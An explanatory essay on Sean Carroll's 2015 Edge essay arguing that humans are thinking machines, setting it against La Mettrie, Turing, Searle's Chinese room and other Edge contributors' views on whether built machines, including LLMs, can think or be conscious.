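# Sean Carroll's "We Are All Machines That Think" and the 2015 Edge debate on thinking machines

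## What did Carroll argue in the 2015 essay?

In *We Are All Machines That Think* (2015), Sean Carroll, a theoretical physicist then at Caltech, argued that human beings are already machines that think, and that the difference between them and the machines people build is shrinking. He wrote the essay, which is about 600 words long, for Edge, an online magazine whose editor, the literary agent John Brockman, asked a large group of scientists, writers and artists one question a year.

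Carroll's title uses "machine" in the broad sense of any physical system whose behaviour follows from its parts and their organisation, which includes bacteria, dogs and people. The word is also used in the debate in its narrower, everyday sense of a built machine, such as a computer or a robot. Carroll's usage rests on physicalism, the view that everything that exists, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. Dualism is the rival view that the mind is a non-material thing distinct from the body. Blum, in *Substance Dualism in Descartes*, calls the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) its most famous proponent.

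### The Edge question

In his introduction to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman wrote that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers can "really" think, refer or be conscious, but that people were now discussing how to deal with the forms of AI that many believed already existed. He mentioned Nick Bostrom on superintelligence and Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He also asked what such machines might think about, whether they would expect civil rights, and whether they and people would include each other in their circles of empathy. Edge put 186 responses online in January, totaling about 131,500 words, and a book followed later that year.

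The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, another contributor, wrote when he posted his own answer that contributors "did not see the other responses before submitting" (Omohundro, 2015, *Edge Essay*). So where Carroll and another contributor disagree and one seems to rebut the other, neither had read the other's answer.

### La Mettrie's machine

Carroll opened with Julien Offray de La Mettrie (1709–1751), a French physician whose best-known book was *L'homme machine* (*Man a Machine*). According to Carroll, La Mettrie derided Descartes's idea of a non-material soul and held that the workings and diseases of the mind are best understood as features of the body and brain.

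La Mettrie's *Man a Machine* supports this account. He complained that Descartes and his followers had counted two substances in man "as if they had seen them". He called the soul "an empty word" and concluded that the whole universe contains a single substance in different forms. Much of his evidence came from medicine. Opium, coffee, hunger and fever change a person's mood and judgement, a soldier still feels the arm he has lost, and soul and body fall asleep together. He also noted that a frog's heart beats for an hour or more after removal, and that a polyp cut into pieces grows into as many animals as there are pieces. From these observations he inferred that living matter moves by itself. If it does, and if the mind's powers rise and fall with the state of the organs, a separate soul is not needed to explain movement or thought.

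A dualist could accept most of those facts. According to *Atheist Therapy* (Wolfe, 2023), the English physician Thomas Browne had agreed a century earlier that the soul needs well-disposed organs for its ordinary actions, but still held that the flesh was only its instrument. La Mettrie's cases show that thought depends on the body, but not that it is purely bodily. He drew that further conclusion mainly because he saw nothing for the soul to explain.

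Scholars differ on what kind of machine La Mettrie had in mind. Vartanian (1967), in *La Mettrie, Julien Offray de (1709–1751)*, describes a purposive, self-moving system of interrelated parts. Its brain receives perceptions as coded symbols, then stores, sorts, compares and combines them. Wolfe thinks it a "glaring error" to read the book as mechanistic materialism, since La Mettrie's machine is a living organism with drives and appetites. He even denies that comparisons with clocks matter much in the book, which is hard to reconcile with a passage that calls the human body "a large watch". But both scholars think La Mettrie was describing something alive and active, which is close to the broad sense of "machine" that Carroll needed.

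Carroll left out La Mettrie's passage on whether a machine could talk, which is the one closest to Edge's question. Descartes had argued in 1637 that an automaton might pass for a monkey but never for a human being, because it could not respond to the meaning of what people said to it. La Mettrie disagreed. The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already made a mechanical duck and flute player, and La Mettrie thought that a "talking man" would take more skill but was "no longer to be regarded as impossible".

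### From particles to thinking machines

Carroll wrote that La Mettrie was "largely on the right track" and offered two reasons from modern science. One was his claim that physicists can now list every particle and force at work in "the matter we directly see around us", living or not, and that the list includes no life force beyond physics. He limited the claim to the matter in things like tables, trees and brains, so open problems such as dark matter do not count against it.

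Carroll made a more modest claim for neuroscience. He called it a much more challenging field than physics and not nearly as far along, but said researchers had made "enormous strides" in connecting thoughts and behaviour with specific actions in the brain. Asked about thinking machines, he replied, "those are my friends you're talking about". He concluded that every human being is a thinking machine and that "the distinction between different types of machines is eroding". He did not give the steps that led from the list of particles to this conclusion about thought.

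That conclusion combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first, that people are machines, follows almost by definition if physicalism is true and "machine" has its broad sense. The second, that the gap between people and built machines is closing, is a claim about technology, and Carroll spent most of the rest of the essay on it.

*We Are All Machines That Think* never defines thinking, and readers on Carroll's blog noticed within days. Robin Herbert objected that "machine" was so loose a term that the title could mean anything. James Cross made the same complaint about "thinking", which could be broad enough to cover whatever runs an algorithm or narrow enough to cover only human brains. A commenter called bostontola offered the missing definitions: a machine processes energy to do work or compute, and thinking is the processing of information, "in a self aware fashion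 if you like". The dispute depends on whether thinking requires self-awareness, because even a pocket calculator processes information, but hardly anyone in 2015 would have called a computer self-aware.

Carroll also did not explain consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Another reader, Kashyap Vasavada, objected that neuroscientists do not understand consciousness, and a commenter called darrelle replied that Carroll had not said they did. The reply is fair, but it does not explain consciousness either. Nor did Carroll claim that the computers of his day could think. About artificial intelligence as a field, he said only that it had proved much harder than many of its pioneers expected.

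### Robots, bodies and conversation

Carroll began his explanation of the difficulty with programmers, who separate hardware from software and imagine that intelligent behaviour is a matter of writing the right code. Evolution, he wrote, "makes no such distinction". Neurons, and the bodies through which they interact with the world, serve as both hardware and software. An engineer can copy a program unchanged from one computer to another, but when a brain learns, it alters the connections between neurons that it then uses to think.

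Carroll then reported that roboticists had found human-seeming behaviour much easier to model in machines when cognition is embodied, meaning that the system has a body that senses and acts. "Give that computer some arms, legs, and a face", he wrote, and it starts to act much more like a person. He did not name a specific robot or experiment.

The most human-seeming machines of the following decade were developed in a different way. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to answer questions and do tasks. Its conversational skill comes from training rather than hand-written code, which fits Carroll's doubt about programming. But training produces a file of numbers that engineers can copy from one set of chips to another, so hardware and software remain separate. The model also doesn't need arms or a face.

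In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a game in which a judge, using text alone, tries to tell a machine from a person. Researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a version with nearly 500 participants, in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), judges took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. They took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human about 23% of the time.

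A Finnish study is more relevant to the question of bodies. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges question a human and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, and expected the model to fail in a language with comparatively little training data. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The researchers subtracted wrong judgements from right ones and divided by the total, which gave a score of 0.03, where 0 means chance and 1 means every judge was right. With so few games the estimate is imprecise, and the data fit a true value anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.36.

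Some judges in the study looked for signs of a body, such as sensory contact with the physical world. This did not help them in the 14 rounds where they relied on it, because they were right as often as they were wrong. But 14 rounds is a small sample, and an earlier result suggests that looking for such signs can help. Segersven and Henttonen note that in a 2025 test among rock climbers, an LLM could reproduce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

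Carroll said that a body makes human-seeming behaviour easier, but he did not call it necessary. LLMs came to seem human in conversation without one, though they learned from text written by people with bodies. A game played in text does not test walking, handling objects or using a face, so his claim about robots may still hold for those abilities.

### Brains that speak through computers

Carroll then approached the boundary "from the other side" by discussing devices that extend human minds. He wrote that brain–computer interfaces were still primitive in 2015 but offered hope that paralysed patients would speak through computers and operate prosthetic limbs directly.

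The hope about speech has come true for at least a few people. A team under Sergey Stavisky and David Brandman at the University of California, Davis, gave a brain–computer interface to Casey Harrell, who was paralysed and had severely impaired speech because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Electrodes across his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, pick up signals when he tries to talk, and the device turns them into words, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports that Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years without a researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences, almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, and rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly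 correct. In formal tests, he tried to say words shown on a screen, and the system decoded more than 99% of them correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. He also used it to move a computer cursor, and he kept a full-time job.

This result comes from one participant in a continuing trial. A second group, the company Paradromics (2026), has since reported a similar, earlier-stage result. It announced in September that the first user of its fully implanted device had chosen her own words in real time and talked with her grandchildren by phone.

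Carroll took such devices as evidence that engineers were "breaking down the barrier between mind and (artificial) machine". The Davis trial gives him limited support. Harrell decides what to say and tries to say it, and the computer does the job that his nerves and muscles no longer can. The computer has become part of how he speaks, but the trial gives no evidence that it shares in his thinking or changes how he thinks.

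Carroll thought this last effect, a change in how people think, was the harder one to predict. His example was work sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Researchers had found that the human brain was better than any computer available in 2015 at quickly analysing certain kinds of visual data, and had developed ways to take the relevant signals straight from the brain, "unmediated by pesky human awareness". The example assumes that a brain can do useful analysis without its owner being aware of it, so Carroll was already treating some cognition as separate from consciousness, though he did not remark on it.

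He expected that people would eventually want to reverse the flow and feed data, and even thoughts, directly into the brain. Augmented people would sift enormous amounts of information, calculate at supercomputer speeds and visualise more than three dimensions of space. The Davis device does not test this prediction, because it only carries words and cursor movements out of the brain.

He closed by returning to La Mettrie, who, "we are told", died at 41 after showing off his constitution by eating a huge quantity of pheasant pâté with truffles. Wolfe lists indigestion, food poisoning and peritonitis as possible causes of death, and Vartanian adds that La Mettrie's enemies seized on the overeating as proof of where materialism leads. Carroll told the story to show that even leading minds of the Enlightenment sometimes behaved irrationally, and he drew from it the advice that people should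 use their new capabilities wisely. Brockman had asked what AIs might want and had raised the danger they might pose, whereas Carroll ended with the choices of people who have computers to help them.

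## If humans are thinking machines, can built machines think?

The steps that Carroll left out are easy to supply:

1. Human beings are wholly physical.
2. Human beings think.
3. So some physical systems think.
4. So being physical does not prevent a thing from thinking.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the last. This defeats one common objection, that a computer cannot think because it is only a machine, meaning matter that obeys the laws of physics. A brain is also a machine in this sense, and people think with their brains.

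If humans are machines that think, it does not follow that a computer can think. Hearts are physical and pump blood, but that doesn't mean a laptop could pump blood. The conclusion about computers requires a further premise about what in a brain produces thought and whether a computer could have it too.

### Are human beings wholly physical?

Carroll defended the first step in two later papers. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argued that everyday things depend entirely on the Core Theory, so nothing about a table or a person could differ unless the underlying fields differed too. The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity where gravity is weak. It is an effective field theory, so its equations are meant to hold only below a certain energy. Carroll argued that once experiments have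 confirmed such a theory within some range, physicists can be confident that it will stay accurate there, even if they need a deeper theory elsewhere.

In his companion paper *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, also from 2021, Carroll wrote that experiments have confirmed the Core Theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to 10<sup>11</sup> electron volts of energy. The chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10<sup>2</sup> electron volts. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's energy limit by a factor of more than a billion for it to fail in a brain for that reason. Undiscovered particles may exist, but experiments would already have detected any that acted on ordinary matter strongly enough to affect a brain. Frank Wilczek, the physicist from whom Carroll took the name "Core Theory", reached much the same view in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015),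 writing that "we do understand the Matter we're made from".

Another physicist, Don Page, drew a different conclusion from Carroll's 2016 book *The Big Picture*. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), he wrote that there is "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. This objection is serious because collider experiments usually involve a few particles at a time, while a human brain contains about 10<sup>27</sup>. Perhaps new laws apply when enough particles form a complex enough whole, an idea known as strong emergence.

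Carroll wrote down what such a law might look like. In the Core Theory, each kind of particle *n* has a fixed mass *m<sub>n</sub>* and a fixed electric charge *q<sub>n</sub>*. A believer in strong emergence could replace them with *m<sub>n</sub>*(*S*) and *q<sub>n</sub>*(*S*), values that depend on the particle's surroundings *S*, for example on how much information those surroundings process. Electrons in a thinking brain would then behave differently from electrons in a rock.

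His main reply was that this would violate locality, the most fundamental principle of quantum field theory. A field at one point responds only to fields at that same point, so being part of a brain cannot in itself affect an electron. In a blog post, *Consciousness and Downward Causation* (2016), he had already said that finding an exception would be the greatest discovery in physics since quantum mechanics. He added in 2021 that a brain is not an extreme environment. Divided into cubes about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> centimetres wide, a standard length for an electron, it would contain less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

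Carroll conceded that existing data do not necessarily rule out laws that apply only to large, complex collections of particles, so Page seems right about the direct evidence. But anyone who relies on such laws has to give up locality and say exactly what replaces it, and the only motive for doing so is puzzles about consciousness. That makes the first step very plausible, though not certain.

*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) raises a more general doubt about whether large things always depend on small ones. People formed that belief by looking at things like cloth, which is woven from threads, and it may not hold at scales far below the atom. If it doesn't, that would be a problem for Carroll's version of physicalism but less of one for the four-step argument, because a brain could be wholly physical even if its smallest parts did not determine everything about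 it.

Explaining what people do also doesn't show that they are wholly physical. Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues against Carroll that the cosmos as a whole could have mental properties without any change to the known laws. Carroll (2021) had already argued that mental properties that leave physical behaviour unchanged cannot explain why people cry at funerals or talk about their experiences. This argument may not answer Simpson, who uses the mental properties to explain why nature is lawful at all.

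How much this matters depends on what "thinking" means. If it means cognition, such as reasoning and remembering, the physics supports the first step quite directly, because cognition shows in what people say and do. If it also means consciousness, the step relies on a philosophical claim that physics alone does not establish. Carroll has not offered a theory of consciousness to fill the gap. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, he said of his paper that the idea "was not to explain how consciousness actually works".

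### A copy, a simulation and a language model

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, described programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In his example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader says no, although the story doesn't include that detail. The example also shows how much a person has to assume before crediting different built machines with understanding.

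In the first case, engineers build an atom-for-atom copy of the reader's brain, put it in a similar body and show it the story. If physicalism is true, the copy understands the story as well as the reader does, because it has everything physical that the reader's understanding depends on. A dualist could disagree, because copying the atoms might not copy the soul. The copy is a built machine, so a physicalist who accepts this case must accept that a built machine could think. But the copy is made of living tissue, so its understanding would not show whether computers can think.

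Now suppose the engineers write a program that simulates the same brain, neuron by neuron, on an ordinary computer, and it gives the same answer. Physicalism alone no longer settles whether the program understands, because the computer is physically very different from the brain. A neuron fires when charged atoms cross its membrane, whereas the computer updates numbers that represent the firing. The argument that the program understands now depends on the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of information processing that different materials could carry out. It also depends on the simulation including whatever processing matters, which might be more than the pattern of firing.

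An LLM can answer the hamburger question too, but it is neither a copy of a brain nor a simulation of one. According to Prospect, a British magazine, engineers train neural networks to give the right outputs without trying to mimic human cognitive processes. Someone who accepts the computational theory could therefore accept that a simulated brain thinks and still doubt that an LLM does. They need evidence about that particular LLM. It might have worked out what an angry customer would do with a burnt hamburger, or it might have relied on similar stories in its training text. Researchers can try to find out which by changing the story in unfamiliar ways or by examining the processing inside the model. The San Diego experiment, in which judges often took an LLM for a person, is some evidence about the LLM's conversation but does not show how it produced its replies.

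### Turing and Searle on humans as machines

People on both sides of the argument about computers had long accepted something close to Carroll's claim that humans are machines that think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had to exclude human beings from his definition of "machine" to make it worth asking whether machines can think. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including experimental methods that produced a working machine its builders could not explain, but to leave out "men born in the usual manner".

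Turing considered allowing every engineering technique for building a thinking machine, but he wanted to exclude people born in the usual way. Requiring the engineers to all be of the same sex would not be enough, he suggested, because they could probably still grow a complete person from a single skin cell. He thought this would deserve the highest praise as biology, but that nobody would call it "constructing a thinking machine". He therefore decided to allow only digital computers.

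Turing did not think that limiting the question to digital computers was as severe a restriction as it looked. A digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine that jumps between a limited number of definite states. He acknowledged that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously, but he thought many machines could usefully be treated that way. This gives some reason to expect that a computer could reproduce a brain's behaviour. Turing preferred to use his imitation game instead of asking whether reproducing that behaviour would amount to thinking.

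Asked whether a machine could think, John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, replied, "We are precisely such machines." He accepted that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one could think, and that some quite different chemistry might also produce thought. But he denied that a computer could understand anything just by running the right program. Ten years later, in *Is the brain’s mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) again separated the two questions, calling the one about programs "completely different" from the one about machines.

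Searle's argument was a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He knew no Chinese, and he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives others, and he can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. He does not know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he does not understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

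The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not understand Chinese.

I don't think this settles it.

In his answer, Searle assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does either. Defenders of the system deny this, but they must give a reason beyond the system's correct answers to think that it understands. Searle complained that they insisted that it does without giving an argument.

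Searle held the same view of the simulated brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The network produces the right answers, but Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes understand them, because the network reproduces the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding. So he accepted that an atom-for-atom copy could think and denied that a simulation could, which is consistent with the claim that humans are thinking machines.

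### Edge contributors who shared the premise

Several other Edge contributors also began from the idea that people are machines or that thought is physical, but they reached different conclusions. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) supplied the premise that Carroll's essay lacked, calling beliefs "a kind of information" and thinking "a kind of computation". He based this on Turing's work on simple machines that can carry out any computable function, and on later models in which networks of simplified neurons do comparable things. If he is right, a built information processor could in principle match or exceed the human mind. He doubted that anyone would build one, because a useful device need not copy a person any more than a car has to copy a horse.

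Pinker admitted that the computational theory has never explained subjective experience. He said that if a robot built to monitor itself asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences, he would take seriously the idea that complex systems have them. An LLM would be a poor subject for this test, since it learns from text in which people ask that question.

Kate Jeffery (2015), a neuroscientist at University College London, reached a similar conclusion with much less argument. She wrote that machine intelligence can "of course" approximate human intelligence, because "we are just meat machines" and less complicated than people like to think. This is a good reply to people who think humans are too special to imitate. But Searle also thought that people were biological machines, and he would have asked whether the imitation had the brain's causal powers or only its outputs.

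The psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo (2015) reached the conclusion furthest from Carroll's, although their phrase for humans, "organic thinking machines", came closest to his wording. They allowed that computers arguably think too, in a broad sense, but saw a deep divide between the two kinds of thinking. Someone who meets a mountain lion on a hike, for example, has a rush of thoughts, such as "I need to stay calm", along with surprise and fear. Drawing on recent work in psychology and philosophy, Gruber and Saucedo argued that this is one process that is both cognitive and emotional, rather than two processes influencing each other. They saw no good evidence that computers process information in this way.

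If they are right, Carroll's claim that the distinction between types of machine is eroding needs some qualification, because computers could get better at many tasks without coming closer to this kind of thinking. Their argument applies more to existing computers than to the simulated brain, which would include the processes behind fear as well as reasoning. They said it was unclear whether anything other than an organism could ever think as organisms do, and that such a thing would have to be very different from a present-day computer.

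In *Don't Be A Chauvinist About Thinking* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo warned against treating adult human thought as the only real kind. She pointed out that psychologists had already had to widen their ideas of thinking to study infants, animals and people from other cultures. A computer that relies on brute force might be thinking in its own way. She also warned against taking the computers of the day as the model, since that would leave out the emotions that sometimes improve human thinking and the help people get from experts and gadgets. She put the best standard for thinking somewhere between the two, without saying where. A broad enough standard would count the LLM in the hamburger example as already thinking, while a narrow enough one might exclude even the simulated brain.

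## Why did other contributors deny that machines think or understand?

Several contributors to Edge's collection seemed to contradict Carroll by saying that machines cannot think. They meant built machines, usually computers, so a reader can agree with both sides. Some denied in principle that such a machine could ever think. Others denied it in practice, for the machines that existed in 2015 or that anyone could foresee. Later events could prove this second group wrong, but the claim that no machine could ever think needs an argument.

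### Who supplies the meaning

The psychologist Arnold Trehub (2015), in *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*, held that no machine has a point of view, by which he meant its own perspective on what its symbols refer to. If a computer prints "rain in Boston", the people reading it connect the words with the weather and the city. Searle made a similar objection to programs, but Trehub applied his to everything people might construct. He was therefore denying in principle that machines can think, though in his three-sentence answer he did not argue that a machine could never acquire a point of view.

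A physicalist can reply that neurons have no labels either, and that nobody reads a person's brain to give its activity meaning. If that activity refers to things, this is presumably because of how the senses and muscles connect it to the world. Built machines can have such connections too. In a driverless car, a pedestrian causes an internal state that makes the car brake, whether or not an engineer looks at that state.

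The car shows that people need not supply all of the meaning, but not that it has a conscious perspective. Trehub probably had such a perspective in mind, since he called people "conscious cognitive observers". But his general claim is false if physicalism is true, because an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be a constructed artifact with a point of view. He may still have been right about the computers of 2015.

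### Machines that people can explain

In *I Think That Machines Can't Think*, Emanuel Derman (2015), a professor of financial engineering at Columbia, argued that a machine does not think as long as he understands the material explanation of its behaviour. He based this on a rule from a book about the philosopher Spinoza: explain mental things only by mental causes and physical things only by physical causes. A strict follower of Spinoza would not say that embarrassment makes a person blush, because embarrassment is the mental description and the blush is physical. Derman expected to reconsider if someone convincingly showed that matter causes mind, or the reverse, but he saw no sign of that yet.

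If neuroscientists one day explained everything that happens in a woman's brain, cell by cell, then by Derman's rule she would stop thinking on the day they finished, although nothing in her had changed. He could answer that the rule applies only to machines, which he defined as things that people or animals have arranged for some use. But then a machine would be disqualified because someone arranged it, and he gave no reason why that should matter. His own example of a blush also counts against the rule, because a blush can have a full physical explanation while the person is still embarrassed. Explaining a machine physically would therefore not rule out a mental description of it.

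In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) wrote that people had, perhaps for the first time, built machines they did not understand. They explained that programmers know each step, but a machine takes billions of steps and its behaviour is not evident from the program. One of their examples was a system that learns from millions of old loan applications which loans were worth granting. The system does better than human readers would, but nobody can tell a rejected applicant how to succeed next year, or tell an executive whether a system that works in Britain will work in Brazil.

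Whether Derman's rule covers the loan system depends on what counts as an explanation. If knowing the parts and the laws they obey is enough, the rule covers the system. But Carroll argued that physicists know the parts and laws of the brain too, so the rule would also imply that people do not think. If an explanation has to show how the behaviour comes about, the rule does not cover the loan system. That would not make it a thinking machine, since not knowing how something works is no evidence that it thinks, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan said that such systems "don't think like us at all". The reply to Derman succeeds either way, because how well he understands a machine does not determine whether it thinks.

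### French fries and free choice

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, flatly denied that machines could think, even in principle: "Computers will never think". In *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?*, Gelernter (2015) argued that no computer can produce french fries as a result, because being french fried is a physical state of a potato and computers produce only information. He argued that happiness is likewise a physical state of a person, and so is not computable. He compared the mind to litmus paper that responds to its surroundings by experiencing them instead of by changing colour. He described a spectrum from focused "thinking-about" to feeling, and said that nothing has a mind without the whole spectrum. He held that computers could imitate some thinking-about but no feeling.

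Gelernter's comparison of happiness with frying is the weak point in his argument. A simulated calculator really does add, as *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out, even though a simulated potato feeds nobody. If happiness is a way of processing information, then simulating it in enough detail would produce it. Gelernter ruled this out by saying that happiness can't exist without a person to be happy, but that is what he needed to prove. The calculator example exposes this gap in his argument, but it doesn't show that happiness is more like adding than like frying. His claim that a variant of the argument applies to any machine is weaker, because if happiness is a physical state, an atom-for-atom copy of a happy person would be happy.

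In *Machines That Think?*, the biologist Stuart Kauffman (2015) also thought that computation was the wrong kind of thing to count as thinking, but for different reasons. He focused on the Turing machine, an abstract model of a device that follows an algorithm, which ordinary computers put into practice. One of his examples was Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. No algorithm can compute Omega, and Kauffman took results of this kind to show that the human mind is not merely algorithmic. But people cannot compute Omega either. They can define it and prove theorems about it, and the example does not show that a computer could not do the same.

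Kauffman's other main argument was about choice. He wrote that to choose, a person must have been able to do otherwise, which classical physics forbids and quantum measurement may allow. Pure chance would not be choice, so he turned to entangled particles, where each measurement changes the odds for the next, and suggested that consciousness might take part in the measuring. This does not challenge Carroll's premise, because the Core Theory is already a quantum theory. Kauffman also did not explain why changing the odds would amount to choosing. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson gives a stock retort to such quantum theories, that their outrageousness is a backhanded compliment to the computational view because it shows what people must resort to for an alternative. The retort mocks these theories without refuting them, but Kauffman's case does need physics that nobody has established.

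Even if Kauffman was right, his argument would exclude only algorithmic computers. In *Mind Body Quantum Mechanics*, he proposed a class of "computers" that people could build and that would not follow algorithms. The science historian George Dyson (2015) made a similar distinction in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*. He said that no single deterministic machine would ever think as people do, but called non-deterministic machines, and networks of deterministic ones, "a different question".

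### Living bodies

Noga Arikha, an associate fellow at the Warburg Institute in London, complained that people still imagine their minds as Descartes did, as if thinking had nothing to do with the body. "We are our bodies", she wrote, and bodily emotions inform how people think. Carroll also wrote that a body makes human-seeming behaviour easier to build, but he mentioned arms, legs and a face, while Arikha had in mind neurotransmitters, enzymes and hormones. She did not believe that anyone could replicate "the embodied emotional being", and she put no time limit on that claim. But she implied that a successful replica would be more than an analogy for thought, so her denial is about what engineers can achieve.

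An artificial heart pumps blood without heart muscle, and a physicalist can ask whether thought could likewise occur without enzymes. Arikha did not say which features of the body matter. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has since tried to identify them, but his subject is consciousness, and he accepts that AI systems have some kind of intelligence.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth criticises a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would behave as before, and it is hard to say at which replacement consciousness would disappear, so perhaps silicon can support it. Seth doubts that such parts are possible. Some neurons seem to fire to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their own metabolism. Nitric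 oxide, which carries signals in the brain, drifts freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. If the parts cannot match the neurons, the person's behaviour might change, which weakens the argument that silicon can support consciousness.

Seth's positive case in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* starts from the brain's job of keeping the body alive. He argues that the brain does this by constantly predicting the body's condition, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen, and that emotions are how those predictions feel from the inside. He thinks this process extends to the metabolism of single cells, which keep rebuilding themselves to resist decay. A program does nothing to maintain the chip that runs it. Seth concedes that he has no conclusive argument and that his position is a minority view. He thinks consciousness may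 well be impossible for ordinary digital computers, but he does not rule it out for machines that are more like brains or living things.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to give them to a machine. Showing that neurons are hard to copy also doesn't show which of their features consciousness needs. People are conscious even though no two of them have identical neurons. These replies weaken Seth's case without refuting it, and Carroll's premise doesn't settle the question, because metabolism is as physical as computation.

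### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thought that people were misled by judging machines the way they judge other people, though the habit works well with people. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) wrote that people who see a machine perform a task assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do the same. A program of the time could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. But it gave each pixel only a probability of belonging to the baby, and it could not reason that pixels at opposite edges of the picture could not both belong to her. Brooks thought a grotesque collage of baby body parts could fool the program, which was also useless for telling a robot where to hold a bottle.

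He said much the same about chess programs. They played better than any human, but they could not explain why one kind of move was better than another, and they could teach a student only by playing against them.

Brooks's denial was a practical one, about the machines of 2015 and "the next few decades". Someone who accepts Carroll's premise can agree with Brooks, since being physical gives a machine no particular competence. The useful reply is that his examples are tests that a later machine might pass. Brooks described work to add "focus of attention" to neural networks and said that nobody knew how long it would take or whether it would fail. A method called attention, which lets a network weigh how much each part of its input matters to the others, is now central to most LLMs.

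Roger Schank, whose story programs Searle had used as his example in 1980, found the same gap in IBM's question-answering program Watson. A clue on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "What is a leg?" and lost because it had not said that the leg was missing. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) argued that Watson did not know what an oddity was and would not even have understood the question of why a disabled person would compete in the Olympics. He was building a program himself, to offer people a relevant story from thousands of recorded ones, but he wrote that people had to index the meaning of each story first and that the program "doesn't know what it is saying".

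Schank's view of the future varied. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schank (2014) said that the robot "just like a person" would never appear in reality. A year later he said only that machines would not think "any time soon". In *Ten questions for, and about, AI*, he answered "Maybe" to the question of whether AI might someday understand an argument, provided it had a complete model of the world and knew how people argue. His denial that machines think is therefore best read as a denial in practice rather than in principle.

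An LLM can now sensibly answer the question about the Olympics. It learned to do so from statistics on huge amounts of text, the kind of method Schank dismissed, so he was wrong about how far that method could go. He could still say that giving a good answer is not the same as understanding. His household robot is a broader test than conversation, because it would have to learn from "you overcooked that again" and get around a home without breaking things.

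### Disbelief for the foreseeable future

The physicist Freeman Dyson (2015), in *I Could Be Wrong*, wrote that he did not believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future, but he gave no reason. He added that if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and that if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant.

In *No Machine Has Ever Thought About The Eternal Questions*, Leo Chalupa (2015), a neurobiologist at George Washington University, accepted that computers think in a narrow sense, because they store information and make decisions by processes similar to those in much human thought. But he argued that no machine had ever asked where it came from, why it was here or where it was going. He believed that asking such questions requires consciousness and a sense of self, which machines were unlikely to acquire in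 the foreseeable future. He wrote that the only viable way to build a machine with the attributes of the human brain was to copy the neuronal circuits behind thinking. A physicalist could accept much of this, since Chalupa allowed that a copy might work.

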